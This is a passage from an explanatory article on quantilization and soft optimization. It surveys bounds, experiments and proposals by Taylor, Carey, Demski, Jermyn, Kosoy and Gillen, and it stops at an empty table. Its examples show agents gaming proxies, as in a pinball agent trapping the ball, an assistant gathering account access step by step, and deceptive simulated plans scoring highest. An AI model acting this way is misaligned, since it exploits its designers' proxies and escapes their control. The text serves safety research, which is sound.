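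His results depend on how good or bad the implicit reward can be. To illustrate them, suppose the explicit rewards in the demonstrations are spread evenly over a continuous range from 0 to 100, and k is 1. The table gives the average performance that each strategy can guarantee:

| Possible implicit rewards | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 49 | 85 | None |
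| Never above 2 | 49 | 67 | None |
| Never below −20 | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Never below −60 | 49 | 35 | 40 |
| No limits | 49 | None | None |

The first row is Taylor's case. The quantilizer averages 95 on the explicit reward and can lose at most k/q = 10 to hidden costs. The maximizer has no guarantee because it takes a single action, which has zero probability in a continuous range. That action's hidden cost could therefore be enormous without affecting the average in the demonstrations.

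If hidden benefits are possible, they can offset larger hidden losses. In the second row, 90% of the demonstrations might be worth 2 more than they seem. The remaining 10%, from which the quantilizer chooses, could then be worth 28 less than they seem while the overall average stays at −1. The guarantee falls from 85 to 67, though quantilizing is still better than copying. Carey's version of the theorem covers any fixed upper limit on hidden benefits.

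When the implicit reward has a lower bound but no upper bound, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. An agent that can lose at most 20 does best by taking the action with the highest score, while one that can lose 60 does best by copying the demonstrations. The 0.1-quantilizer does worse than the maximizer in both cases, because every action in the top 10% could incur the full loss. With no bound in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some actions more often than D and others less often, so it could multiply a huge hidden loss or give up a huge hidden benefit.

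*When to use quantilization* argues that the case without limits is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have enormous good or bad consequences. Quantilization might still suit narrower tasks if four conditions hold. Doing somewhat better than the human demonstrator must be enough, people must convey everything important through either the proxy or their demonstrations, the AI must not make very good side effects less frequent, and the proxy must reward improvement enough to justify departing from imitation. Carey wrote that it was still unclear whether realistic tasks meet these conditions.

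### Tests on three games

Carey also tested small quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a learning agent can exploit the proxy. He trained each quantilizer to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and compared it with an agent that imitated all of them and an agent that maximized the proxy:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
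|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The evidence is therefore weak that a designer who already has good demonstrations would do better by quantilizing than by copying them.

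The results don't match the theory either. Only Video Pinball met the theorem's assumption, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. Carey points out that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while his networks only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations. The best 1% of the Video Pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. Hopper had roughly ten times as many demonstrations, so its most selective quantilizer had more to imitate.

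### When the premises fail

The theorem does not establish whether a higher proxy score brings anything the designers want. That depends on how informative the proxy is among the actions people actually take. In the Hopper demonstrations, people whose robots leaned forward more also tended to do better at the real task, so selecting for lean helped. In Video Pinball, lowering q allowed a higher expected cost without clearly raising even the proxy score.

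A proxy can also be misleading throughout the reference distribution. Suppose the 1% of human actions with the highest scores are harmful and the rest are not. A 0.01-quantilizer then causes harm every time. The bound still holds, since 100% is 100 times 1%, but the quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer. A 0.1-quantilizer would cause harm 10% of the time.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) states the argument for quantilization as a limit on risk. If an action drawn from the reference distribution has a probability below c of causing a catastrophe, choosing from the best fraction q of actions raises that probability to at most c/q. This limit exceeds 100% when c is larger than q, so it is useful only if disasters are rarer in the reference distribution than the successes the agent is looking for.

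Demski thinks this could happen if an AI system used quantilization to select other AI systems with the right values. Few systems would both fit human feedback well and have those values, so q must be very small. Many other systems could have equally coherent but different values, and a random draw may well produce one of them. The chance of drawing a dangerous system could then exceed the q needed to find a good one.

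Any protection a quantilizer offers comes from its reference distribution, D. If D gave every achievable outcome the same probability, the quantilizer's choices would depend only on expected utilities, and Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem would apply to it. A distribution of human actions can avoid this if people rarely seize power, but obtaining such a distribution is a separate problem.

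The limit on average cost can fail too. One example, from the comments on *When to use quantilization*, is a school that hires a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works best if the candidates have only a fixed, limited amount of "counterfeit performance", meaning test scores they raised without teaching better. But if all the teachers exploit the test as far as they can, there may be no such limit.

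MIRI says quantilizers are also weak when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half the actions in the reference distribution have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. Sampling from the distribution then gives an average of zero. But if the actions with the highest proxy scores are all harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time. Taylor's bound doesn't rule this out because it counts only the harms. The expected harm under the reference distribution is 500, so the bound allows the quantilizer an expected harm of up to 5,000.

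### Whether the bounded cost is acceptable

If all its premises hold, the theorem shows that the q-quantilizer gets the most proxy utility for a given worst-case cost. The designers still have to decide whether that cost is low enough for the quantilizer to be safe to use. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster may be tolerable if the disaster is a damaged parcel, but few people would accept that chance of human extinction. The figure also applies to a single decision, and an agent that makes many decisions can accumulate much more risk.

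To set q sensibly, designers need to know how much expected cost they can tolerate and how much the reference distribution already causes. If people cause some accident once in a million actions and the designers can accept a chance of 1 in 1,000, then q must be at least 0.001. They could also derive q from a limit on the proxy's average error, but they would have to know that limit.

The rate of a disaster under the reference distribution is hard to establish if the disaster has never happened. If designers have watched people take 10,000 independent actions without a disaster, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The corresponding limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is about a 3% chance of disaster each time it acts. The true risk may be far lower, but proving that would take many more observations or a separate argument for why people are so unlikely to cause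 the disaster.

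## The reference distribution and long sequences of decisions

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its reference distribution. Designers therefore need a distribution that is safe and that contains good actions often enough for a quantilizer with a moderate q to find them. Random behaviour contains them too rarely. One commenter imagined a humanoid robot whose job is to make coffee. Almost all random signals to its motors would leave it twitching on the floor, so q would have to be astronomically small to get any coffee, and 1/q would then be so large that the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

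The commenter instead suggested letting people steer the robot with a joystick. If they succeed in making coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over a good model of their behaviour should nearly always succeed, because successful attempts fill the best quarter of the distribution. The commenter compared the result to a human imitator combined with a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which is enough to choose among four attempts.

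### Predicting people too well

A model of human behaviour may leave a quantilizer with only one likely action to choose from. One reader of the proposal asked whether a very accurate model would predict, with near certainty, what the person will do. If the model is less accurate, the other actions it assigns probability to reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than those of the person.

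Suppose the model assigns 99.9% probability to one action. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the best 1% of the distribution. The other actions make up at most a tenth of that 1%, so the quantilizer takes the predicted action at least 90% of the time. Its other picks come from the remaining 0.1% of the distribution. If some of those are errors in the model, the quantilizer can make them up to 100 times more frequent.

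The person who replied had no great answer, but pointed out that people often fail to follow a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. The designers could vary the circumstances and ask the model what the person would do in each. They could reorder a list of choices, make the person feel slightly warmer or colder, or have the person think of some random words first. Some changes can make the answer worse, such as changing the temperature when the decision is whether to wear a jacket. The person who replied thought the method would be fine in most cases, especially if designers adapted it to each kind of task.

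Varying the circumstances also weakens the evidence for safety, because people's track record shows what they actually do, not what they would do after thinking of random words.

### Quantilizing a language model

Language models offer more variety because they can produce many answers to the same request. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considered a model trained to continue human text. Designers could prompt it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a task, and have it write that person's plan. A quantilizer would draw many such plans and return one of the best.

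A single draw gives roughly the plan that a random good person would follow. That plan is very unlikely to lead to world domination, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the reference distribution. Even one draw carries some risk, because the model may write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

Designers can get better plans by changing the prompt or by drawing more samples. A prompt that describes the writer as extremely capable should produce plans as good as those of the best humans. But it also makes bad outcomes more likely, for instance if the imagined writer is a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. With many samples, the best plan may come from a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or from the same extremely capable biologist having the best insight of their life. It may also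 come from a simulated deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

These two methods can make each other more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million comes from a deceptive AI, and such plans always score highest. The best of 1,000 draws is then deceptive about one time in 1,000. If asking for extreme capability raises the share of deceptive plans to one in 10,000, the best of 1,000 is deceptive almost 10% of the time. The bound still holds relative to the new prompt, but it no longer compares the agent with ordinary human behaviour.

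Jermyn also thinks that quantilizing brings too little for what it costs. Researchers often measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. Returning the best of N draws provides about log₂ N bits:

| Draws | Bits of optimization | Largest possible increase in expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 times |

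The computation and the possible harm grow in proportion to the number of draws, while the bits of optimization grow only with the logarithm of that number. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper suggested that a quantilizer might get much of the benefit of maximizing without proportional harm if designers required low impact only in some restricted domain. Taylor called this "targeted impact". Jermyn couldn't follow the argument, because it seemed to lead to the same algorithm as before, and he asked for an explanation.

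One commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, such as an agent that searches for whatever scores highest, not to make generative models safer. This advantage depends on the training distribution being safe and on the task not requiring much filtering. The commenter thought that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, and that developers might avoid the computation that sampling requires by training a second model on the filtered answers.

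The reply answers Jermyn's complaint about safety but leaves quantilizing useful for only a narrow range of tasks. Quantilizing adds risk if a plain language model can already do the task, and it needs too many samples if good answers are extremely rare.

Another commenter argued that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly speaking, the theorem limits only the average hidden cost under the reference distribution, but rare actions with very high costs make that average hard to estimate. An action with a cost of a trillion adds 1 to the average if its probability is one in a trillion, and 1,000 if its probability is one in a billion.

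A third commenter proposed raising the standard gradually. If the training data include scores, developers can ask the model for an answer that would score in the top 5%. They can then add its answers to the data, which raises the threshold for the top 5%. The model would only have to imitate a fairly good biologist by the current standard, rather than the world's best. Jermyn accepted that slow improvement might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to alien behaviour, but he didn't find this very comforting, since a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous system. His concern is reasonable, because if each round's answers replaced the old data completely, five rounds at 5% would allow the expected hidden cost to grow by a factor of 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

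### Making safe solutions common

In June 2017, Stuart Armstrong wrote that whether quantilization works depends on the set of available actions. It works well when most of the actions above the cutoff have a high proxy score and a low hidden cost. If the cutoff is too low, the quantilizer includes many mediocre actions, and if it is too high, only the extreme and costly ones remain. If every high-scoring action is costly, no cutoff helps, because the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

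He also suggested letting the agent choose among all actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum, instead of among the best fraction of actions. This avoids mediocre results but makes it more likely that every acceptable action is harmful. It also loses Taylor's bound. If the maximum is 100 and only one human action in a million scores above 95, an agent that requires a score above 95 behaves like a quantilizer with q = 0.000001.

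Armstrong's remedy was to set up the task so that safe solutions are easy to find. Suppose an AI's task is to make one paperclip, with its utility capped at 1. The designers leave it manipulator arms and basic machinery for melting and stretching steel. Since people can see how they would make a paperclip with this equipment, the AI probably can too. Many slight variations on that plan should also be safe and score nearly as well, so plenty of good actions will be above the cutoff.

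This works for tasks people already know how to do. For a task nobody can solve, designers can't point to a safe solution and arrange the equipment around it. The plan also relies on human predictions of what the AI could do, and Armstrong acknowledged that these predictions may be wrong.

### Learning what counts as safe

If designers can't write down a safe distribution, an AI might learn one from human feedback. Abram Demski explored this in July 2018 under the name "recursive quantilization". The AI has to search for a hypothesis that fits the feedback, and that search can exploit flaws in the feedback, just as a search for plans can exploit flaws in a proxy. Demski therefore proposed quantilizing the search for hypotheses too. But this requires a safe distribution over hypotheses, which the AI also has to learn, and this leads to an infinite regress.

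He hoped to avoid the regress by learning a single distribution for every level, which would capture something like the human sense that a way of doing something isn't "fishy". The AI would start with very broad assumptions, barely optimize, and mostly ask people questions. Demski mainly worried that people would struggle to answer them. People can judge a plan, but it is much harder to judge whether a whole distribution contains only plans that the utility function evaluates correctly, and harder still to judge a distribution over such distributions. He thought the idea looked fairly hopeless but wanted to see where it led.

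*Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) turned the idea into a formal model. Each candidate in this model is a program that contains an answer to the user's problem, a value function for ranking candidates, a distribution of candidates that it considers safe, and a setting for how hard to optimize. The system works as follows:

1. It draws three candidates.
2. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the optimization setting from the last.
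3. It quantilizes with these three parts, which produces a new candidate.
4. It repeats this until further rounds no longer change the distribution of candidates.

Human feedback can revise any of these parts. If people say an answer is bad, the system lowers the probability of candidates that give it. If they provide records of human behaviour, it favours candidates whose safe distributions fit those records. People can also object to how a candidate reasons, and teach the value functions to give low scores to suspicious code. Designers therefore don't have to get the proxy, the reference distribution or the method of learning them exactly right in advance.

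Demski found two serious faults in the model. First, the system translates each piece of feedback into an update only once, so it can't later reinterpret what people meant. Second, feedback can fail to correct a bad starting distribution. Harmful candidates in the first round might select successors that look harmless but have subtle flaws, and then disappear. Feedback about the final candidates would then no longer reach the ones that caused the problem.

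His revised model, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, works with systems that answer questions, including questions about how to judge other such systems. People supply the first safe distribution and a first scoring rule that applies their feedback literally. The systems produced by the first round then supply both for the next round, and they may interpret the same feedback more intelligently. No system evaluates itself. If people object to something, the first round rules out every system that does it, and can also rule out systems that fail to object when others do it. The feedback therefore always affects the starting point, however much later rounds reinterpret it.

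This holds for an ideal version that has all the feedback from the beginning. In practice, people would add feedback as they saw early results. Demski warns that a partly trained system may by then be so sure that people are mistaken about something important that it ignores their new feedback.

A larger problem is that each round of quantilizing can increase the risk of catastrophe. If each round allows that risk to grow tenfold, a chance of one in a million could become a certainty after six rounds. Demski hoped that as systems improved, they would also get better at detecting catastrophes, so that the risk would fall from round to round. If it started at 1% and halved each round, the total would never exceed 2%, but he couldn't show that it would fall fast enough. A bad value function can also lead to a bad choice in the next round, which leads to more bad choices, and the process doesn't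 necessarily correct them.

A comment on the post suggests limiting each round to small changes to an existing system. The designers would then need to assume only that small changes to a good system are rarely catastrophic. Each new system would also have to be better than the last, perhaps with half the risk, or the process would stop. But a small change can have large effects later. For example, a system might keep its values but come to approve of a successor with the opposite values. The previous system also estimates the risk, so a single bad estimate could defeat the safeguard.

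Feedback therefore removes the need for a perfect reference distribution for the task itself, but the first system must be good enough to improve its successors reliably.

### Ordinary steps and extraordinary plans

Even with a good reference distribution, a quantilizer that makes many decisions can end up far from human behaviour. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

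Suppose an AI assistant decides each week whether to ask for access to one more of a company's accounts. A human assistant asks in one week out of ten, independently of earlier weeks. If extra access always helps with the week's work, asking makes up the best tenth of the weekly distribution, so an AI assistant that quantilizes each week at q = 0.1 asks every time. After ten weeks, it controls ten more accounts. Each request was ordinary, but the chance that a human would ask ten weeks in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

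In general, quantilizing a single step multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Over n steps, the factors multiply too, so the probability of a sequence, and with it the expected hidden cost, can grow by as much as

(1/q)ⁿ = 10¹⁰ for q = 0.1 and n = 10.

The table compares the alternatives:

| How the assistant chooses | Largest increase in expected hidden cost | Chance of ten requests in a row |
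|---|---|---|
| Imitates humans | None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Quantilizes the whole ten-week plan at q = 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 1 billion |
| Quantilizes each week at q = 0.79 | About 10 times | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Quantilizes each week at q = 0.1 | 10 billion times | Certain |

Quantilizing the whole plan keeps the original guarantee but gives the assistant little power. The assistant gets 3.3 bits of optimization for all ten weeks, compared with 33 if it quantilizes each week at 0.1. If it spreads the 3.3 bits evenly, it can discard only the worst fifth of its options each week. On a task with thousands of steps, it would act almost exactly like an imitator. A designer can lower q for the whole plan to get more power, but the guarantee weakens accordingly.

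Taylor's paper identifies a case in which step-by-step quantilizing is safe. Suppose that the decisions are independent games, and that the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each one. If humans incur an expected cost of kᵢ in game i, a 0.1-quantilizer incurs at most 10kᵢ there. Its total is then at most

10k₁ + 10k₂ + … + 10kₙ = 10(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ).

The factor stays at 10 no matter how many games there are. The assumption that costs are independent might suit a robot that handles thousands of unrelated parcels and occasionally dents one. It fails for the assistant, because the danger comes from having access to all the accounts at once. Plans to gain power are generally like this, since each step is harmless unless the others follow.

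### Kosoy's quantilal control

In April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to situations in which one decision affects the next. She models these situations as a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent receives a known reward R(s) in each state s, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

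A reference policy σ, such as a model of a human operator, replaces the reference distribution. Each state has a hidden, nonnegative penalty, and the designers know only that it averages at most 1 when the agent follows σ. Kosoy looks for the policy π that does best if the penalties are as bad as this limit allows. She calls this policy "quantilal".

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that π spends in state s, with earlier moments counting for more, and let Z_σ(s) be the same for the reference policy. The worst possible penalties are concentrated in the state where π increases the share of time by the largest factor. The guaranteed value of π is therefore

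average reward − η × (the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) in any state s),

where η is a positive number that determines how much the penalty matters. If π ever enters a state that σ never visits, the ratio is infinite and π has no guarantee at all.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 in the aisles, 5 in the corridor and 10 on the loading dock. Human operators keep it there for 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, and η is 0.5. If the robot can divide its time however it likes, some of its options are (the example is an addition to Kosoy's post):

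| Time in aisles, corridor and dock | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 19%, 1% | 1.85 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 20%, 76%, 4% | 4.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0%, 95%, 5% | 5.25 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 0%, 90%, 10% | 5.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 10 | 100 | −40 |

The third option is best, and a 0.2-quantilizer would choose it. Usually, though, an agent can't divide its time freely. It may have to cross the corridor to reach the dock, for example. The quantilal policy then isn't the same as sampling from the best fraction of anything.

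This approach can identify the assistant's plan as extraordinary if the states include enough information. The human policy would reach the state "has access to ten more accounts" about once in ten billion tries. A policy that always reaches it would have a ratio of about ten billion, and the penalty would outweigh any reward from tidier bookkeeping. But if the state describes only the current week's work, the hidden penalty can't depend on how much access the assistant has accumulated, so the analysis misses the danger.

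Kosoy proved that, like an ordinary optimal policy, the quantilal policy requires the agent to know only its current state and how much time has passed, not how it reached that state. If rewards are discounted by a fixed percentage at each step, the agent doesn't need to know the time either. Unlike an ordinary maximizer in such a process, it may have to choose at random.

The policy is also not much harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. Kosoy first gave a method that gets as close as desired to the quantilal policy in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A follow-up by Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds it exactly by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in state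 s while taking action a. The constraints ensure that these shares are possible given how the world works, that the agent avoids states the reference policy never visits, and that the guaranteed value accounts for the worst penalty. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability

φ(s, a) / (sum of φ(s, b) over all actions b).

The number of states is the main obstacle in practice. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 possible states, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Recording enough history to detect extraordinary plans adds many more states. The agent also needs to know the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. Kosoy planned to extend the work to agents that learn these things as they go and to worlds they can only partly observe.

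### Sampling a plan piece by piece

Jeremy Gillen suggested in January 2023 that an agent could choose one action at a time and still follow a distribution over whole plans. It would first assign a probability to each complete plan. Then it would sample the first action from that distribution, the second action given the first, and so on.

Over two weeks of the assistant's job, humans make two requests 1% of the time, one request 18% of the time and none 81% of the time. If more requests always score better, the best tenth of plans is the 1% with two requests and half of the 18% with one. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans therefore asks twice with 10% probability and once with 90% probability. To get this result step by step, the assistant asks in the first week with 55% probability. If it has asked, it asks again in the second week with only 18% probability, and if it hasn't, it asks then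 for certain.

Two requests in a row now have a probability of 10%, ten times the human rate, as the bound allows. Quantilizing each week separately would have made them certain. The assistant becomes more restrained after the first request because it accounts for how unusual the whole plan would be. Gillen's method therefore doesn't need Taylor's assumption of independent costs. Where the costs are independent, he expects his method to look like quantilizing each action separately.

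The agent doesn't have to choose actions in the order it will carry them out. Gillen imagines a planner that works backwards from the goal, finds the conditions that must hold along the way, and then quantilizes towards each one. He thinks a powerful model that can fill in any missing part of a plan would make this fairly natural.

One commenter questioned whether the agent could get the step-by-step probabilities right. If these probabilities match the overall distribution exactly, individually likely actions can't combine into an unlikely plan. But the commenter suspected that such exact factorizations are rare, in which case the original problem would return in another form.

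The example shows why they are hard to obtain. The assistant's 55% comes from comparing all the possible two-week plans. With ten possible actions each week, a ten-week job has ten billion plans, so a real agent would have to estimate the probabilities, and small errors can accumulate. If each estimate makes a harmful sequence 10% more likely than it should be, the sequence becomes 2.6 times as likely after ten steps and about 14,000 times as likely after a hundred. The errors might cancel out, but an agent searching for high scores has no reason to prefer plans in which they do.

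Gillen thinks people could build such a planner by hand for low to medium levels of optimization, but might have to train it for more general and powerful systems. The safety of long plans would then depend on how accurately the planner estimates the probability of sequences that rarely appear in its training data.

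## Choosing how hard to optimize from a bound on the proxy's error

Designers can use Taylor's limit on hidden costs to choose a quantilizer's q only if they know how much cost the reference distribution D already causes and how much they can accept. Jeremy Gillen thinks they know neither. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) instead derives how hard to optimize from what designers know about the proxy's reliability. The more accurate an agent's proxy is, the harder it can optimize and the further it can move from D.

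Gillen was partly answering Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, who had asked what a quantilizer's reference distribution and threshold should be. Abram Demski had wished for a theory of Goodhart's law that would tell developers how best to set the tradeoff between alignment and capability, and Gillen told a commenter that he had exactly such a theory.

His method starts from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error over cases like those it trained on. Jessica Taylor had already shown how such a limit can determine q.

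### A limit on the average error

In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor assumes that the proxy U is close to the true utility V on average over the reference distribution:

E_D[|U(a) − V(a)|] ≤ k.

The proxy can still be far off for rare actions. Taylor looks for the way of choosing actions that gives the highest expected true utility when the errors fall in the worst possible places. In the worst case, every error is an overestimate, because an underestimate would mean the action is better than it looks. The difference U − V is then a hidden loss that is never negative and averages at most k under D. Taylor's optimality theorem covers this case, so the best method is a quantilizer, with q determined by k. The agent can also do nothing, which has zero utility, and should do so unless the quantilizer guarantees more.

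Suppose the proxy scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005. The best fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the errors can lower the true average by at most k/q:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest loss to errors | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
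| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The best setting here is q = √(2k) = 0.1, so halving q, which adds one bit of optimization, requires a proxy whose average error is a quarter as large. If k is above 0.5, no setting guarantees a positive result and the agent should do nothing.

### From one estimate to a distribution

Gillen came across Taylor's proof a few days before he published his own. His version replaces the single estimate U with a distribution φ over utility functions. For each policy π, φ gives the probability of each possible true utility between 0 and 1, and this distribution can be narrow for some policies and wide for others. Designers could train φ on good and bad demonstrations of a task that people have labelled with utilities.

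The derivation has five steps:

1. The designers measure how well φ predicts true utilities. The error for one policy is −log φ(V(π) | π), which is low if φ gave the true value a high probability density and high if it didn't. The generalization bound limits the average error under D to B:

   E_D[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B.

2. The agent chooses policies from a new distribution P, which it makes by multiplying each policy's probability under D by a weight L(π) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

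3. Gillen defines q for any such distribution as the average weight under D divided by the largest weight. A quantilizer has a weight of 1 for the best fraction q and 0 for the rest, which gives the usual q. If the best 10% of policies have a weight of 1, the next 20% a weight of ½ and the others 0, then q is 0.2.

4. No policy is more than 1/q times as likely under P as under D, so the average of any nonnegative cost grows by at most that factor. The error in step 1 can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. Gillen therefore adds a constant C, the highest log density that φ ever assigns. (His formula gives C the opposite sign, which must be a slip.) The bound on the chosen policies is then

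   E_P[−log φ(V(π) | π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

5. Many utility functions satisfy this inequality, and any of them could be the true one. The agent works out the lowest expected utility that P could have under any of them, and picks the P for which this lowest value is highest.

A smaller q lets the agent concentrate on policies that look better, but it loosens the bound, which allows worse utility functions. The best P balances these two effects.

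For example, suppose φ puts 90% of its probability within 0.05 of an estimate and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the range from 0 to 1. The density is 9 inside this band and 1/9 outside, so the error is −2.2 if the true value is inside and 2.2 if it is outside. Adding C = 2.2 makes these 0 and 4.4. If at most 1% of true values under D are outside their bands, B + C is 0.044. At q = 0.1, the right side of the inequality is 0.44, so at most 10% of the chosen policies can miss their bands, which is the original 1% divided by q.

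### How accurate the proxy has to be

Designers can estimate B by testing φ on labelled cases held back from training. If φ misses badly on 10 of 1,000 such cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%, provided that later cases come from the same distribution. Without such data they need a theoretical bound, which may be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a handwritten-digit classifier's error to about 16%, although its estimated true error is 1.8%.

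The table shows how much value the agent in the example with bands would lose because of such a gap, assuming that the estimates are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95, that a policy outside its band is worth nothing, and that every other policy is worth the lowest value in its band.

| Known limit on bad misses under D | Best q | Bits of optimization | Largest chance that the chosen policy is a bad miss | Guaranteed utility |
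|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.54 | 0.9 | 29% | 0.41 |
| 1.8% | 0.19 | 2.4 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 4.5 | 2% | 0.86 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0014 | 9.5 | 0.07% | 0.90 |

With the loose bound, the agent is limited to less than one bit of optimization, even if its proxy is actually as good as the one in the second row. Using nearly ten bits requires a proxy that is badly wrong in only one in a million familiar cases. Gillen acknowledges that his method will strongly limit what agents can do until people have much better ways of teaching them values.

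The constant C can loosen the bound further. Suppose φ gives half the policies a peak density of 1,000 and spreads its probability evenly over the range for the other half. Even if φ's peaks are always in the right place, B + C is about 3.5, because each evenly spread prediction counts as a large error compared with the peaked ones. At q = 0.1, the right side of the inequality is 35, which rules out almost nothing. Gillen lists this as an open problem. Giving each policy its own constant, equal to the highest log density for that policy, would remove the looseness in this example.

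Gillen is more optimistic about teaching an agent when to be uncertain. Human values are complex, so a model of them may generalize badly, but a rule such as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training data" is simple. An agent that follows it would avoid strange outcomes without its designers having to list them. The designers could give it a goal for one task, such as running an experiment, and leave it uncertain about everything unrelated. Gillen would like to use such an agent to assist with alignment research.

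The Arbital entry on Goodhart's curse had considered a similar idea, an AI that is averse to risk over a broad range of possible true utilities. It warned that a sufficiently cautious AI might never act, or that its programmers might switch off the caution wherever that seemed safe. Gillen regards his method as a formal version of this idea. The agent can act because it uses the bound to determine how much caution is enough, though he accepts that people would still be tempted to bypass the limits.

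### Why not cut off the top as well?

Taylor's theorem supports keeping the highest-scoring actions as long as designers know nothing about where the proxy's errors are. Alex Altair questioned keeping them in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (Altair, 2023), and Gillen answered that under a different assumption the best distribution sometimes leaves them out.

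He had seen this in his own toy examples, where he invented a φ, made up a bound more than ten times looser than the actual error, and had a computer search for the best P. Some of the results were ordinary quantilizers. Others left out the highest-scoring policies because their φ scores were too uncertain.

A commenter on Gillen's post explained the pattern. The best P always consists of some set of policies in the same proportions as under D. If it included a policy at less than full weight, the agent could shift probability from the worst policies in the set to that one and do better without changing q. Gillen concluded that his agent in effect quantilizes by the lowest value a policy might have. A simplified example, in which these lowest values are fixed in advance, shows the difference:

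| Type of plan | Share of D | Expected utility under φ | Lowest plausible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1% | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Skilled | 9% | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A 0.09-quantilizer that ranks plans by expected utility keeps all the experimental plans and most of the skilled ones. This gives an expected utility of 0.86 but a guaranteed utility of only 0.73. If it ranks plans by their lowest plausible utility instead, it keeps only skilled plans, which gives an expected utility of 0.85 and a guaranteed utility of 0.8. In Gillen's full method, the lowest plausible utilities also depend on P, so the agent has to find P and those utilities together.

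According to a second reply to Altair, cutting off the top can be enough for a task like stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile will do. It helps less with a task like curing cancer, where people want the AI to do something humans almost never do.

Altair also asked why the agent should sample at all, instead of always taking the action at the 99th percentile. Gillen answered that randomizing is a way to stay close to D. Always taking one action departs further from D than sampling from a wide part of it, so what designers know about D is less useful for predicting the result. But he also thinks always taking the action at the 99th percentile should be fine under slightly different assumptions. If designers know exactly how true values and errors are distributed, they can calculate the best percentile and have the agent take that action every time. However, small mistakes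 about the distributions, especially about the errors, can change the calculated percentile a lot.

### When a Bayesian correction is enough

Gillen and four others studied such cases at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme. They asked what an agent would have to know for expected utility maximization to be a mistake from its designers' point of view. They concluded in a June 2023 report that an agent with correct beliefs about its proxy's errors doesn't need to be mild. It can replace each proxy score with the average true value of actions with that score, and maximize the corrected number.

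The corrected choice can look mild. In one of the team's simulations, each proxy score had a normally distributed error whose standard deviation varied randomly between actions. The actions with the best expected true value had fairly low proxy scores, while very high scores were a sign of a large error. A simpler version, added here for illustration, shows why. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of actions and 10 for the other 10%, and the agent can't tell which actions are which.

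| Proxy score | Expected true value | What an agent expects if it assumes small errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|
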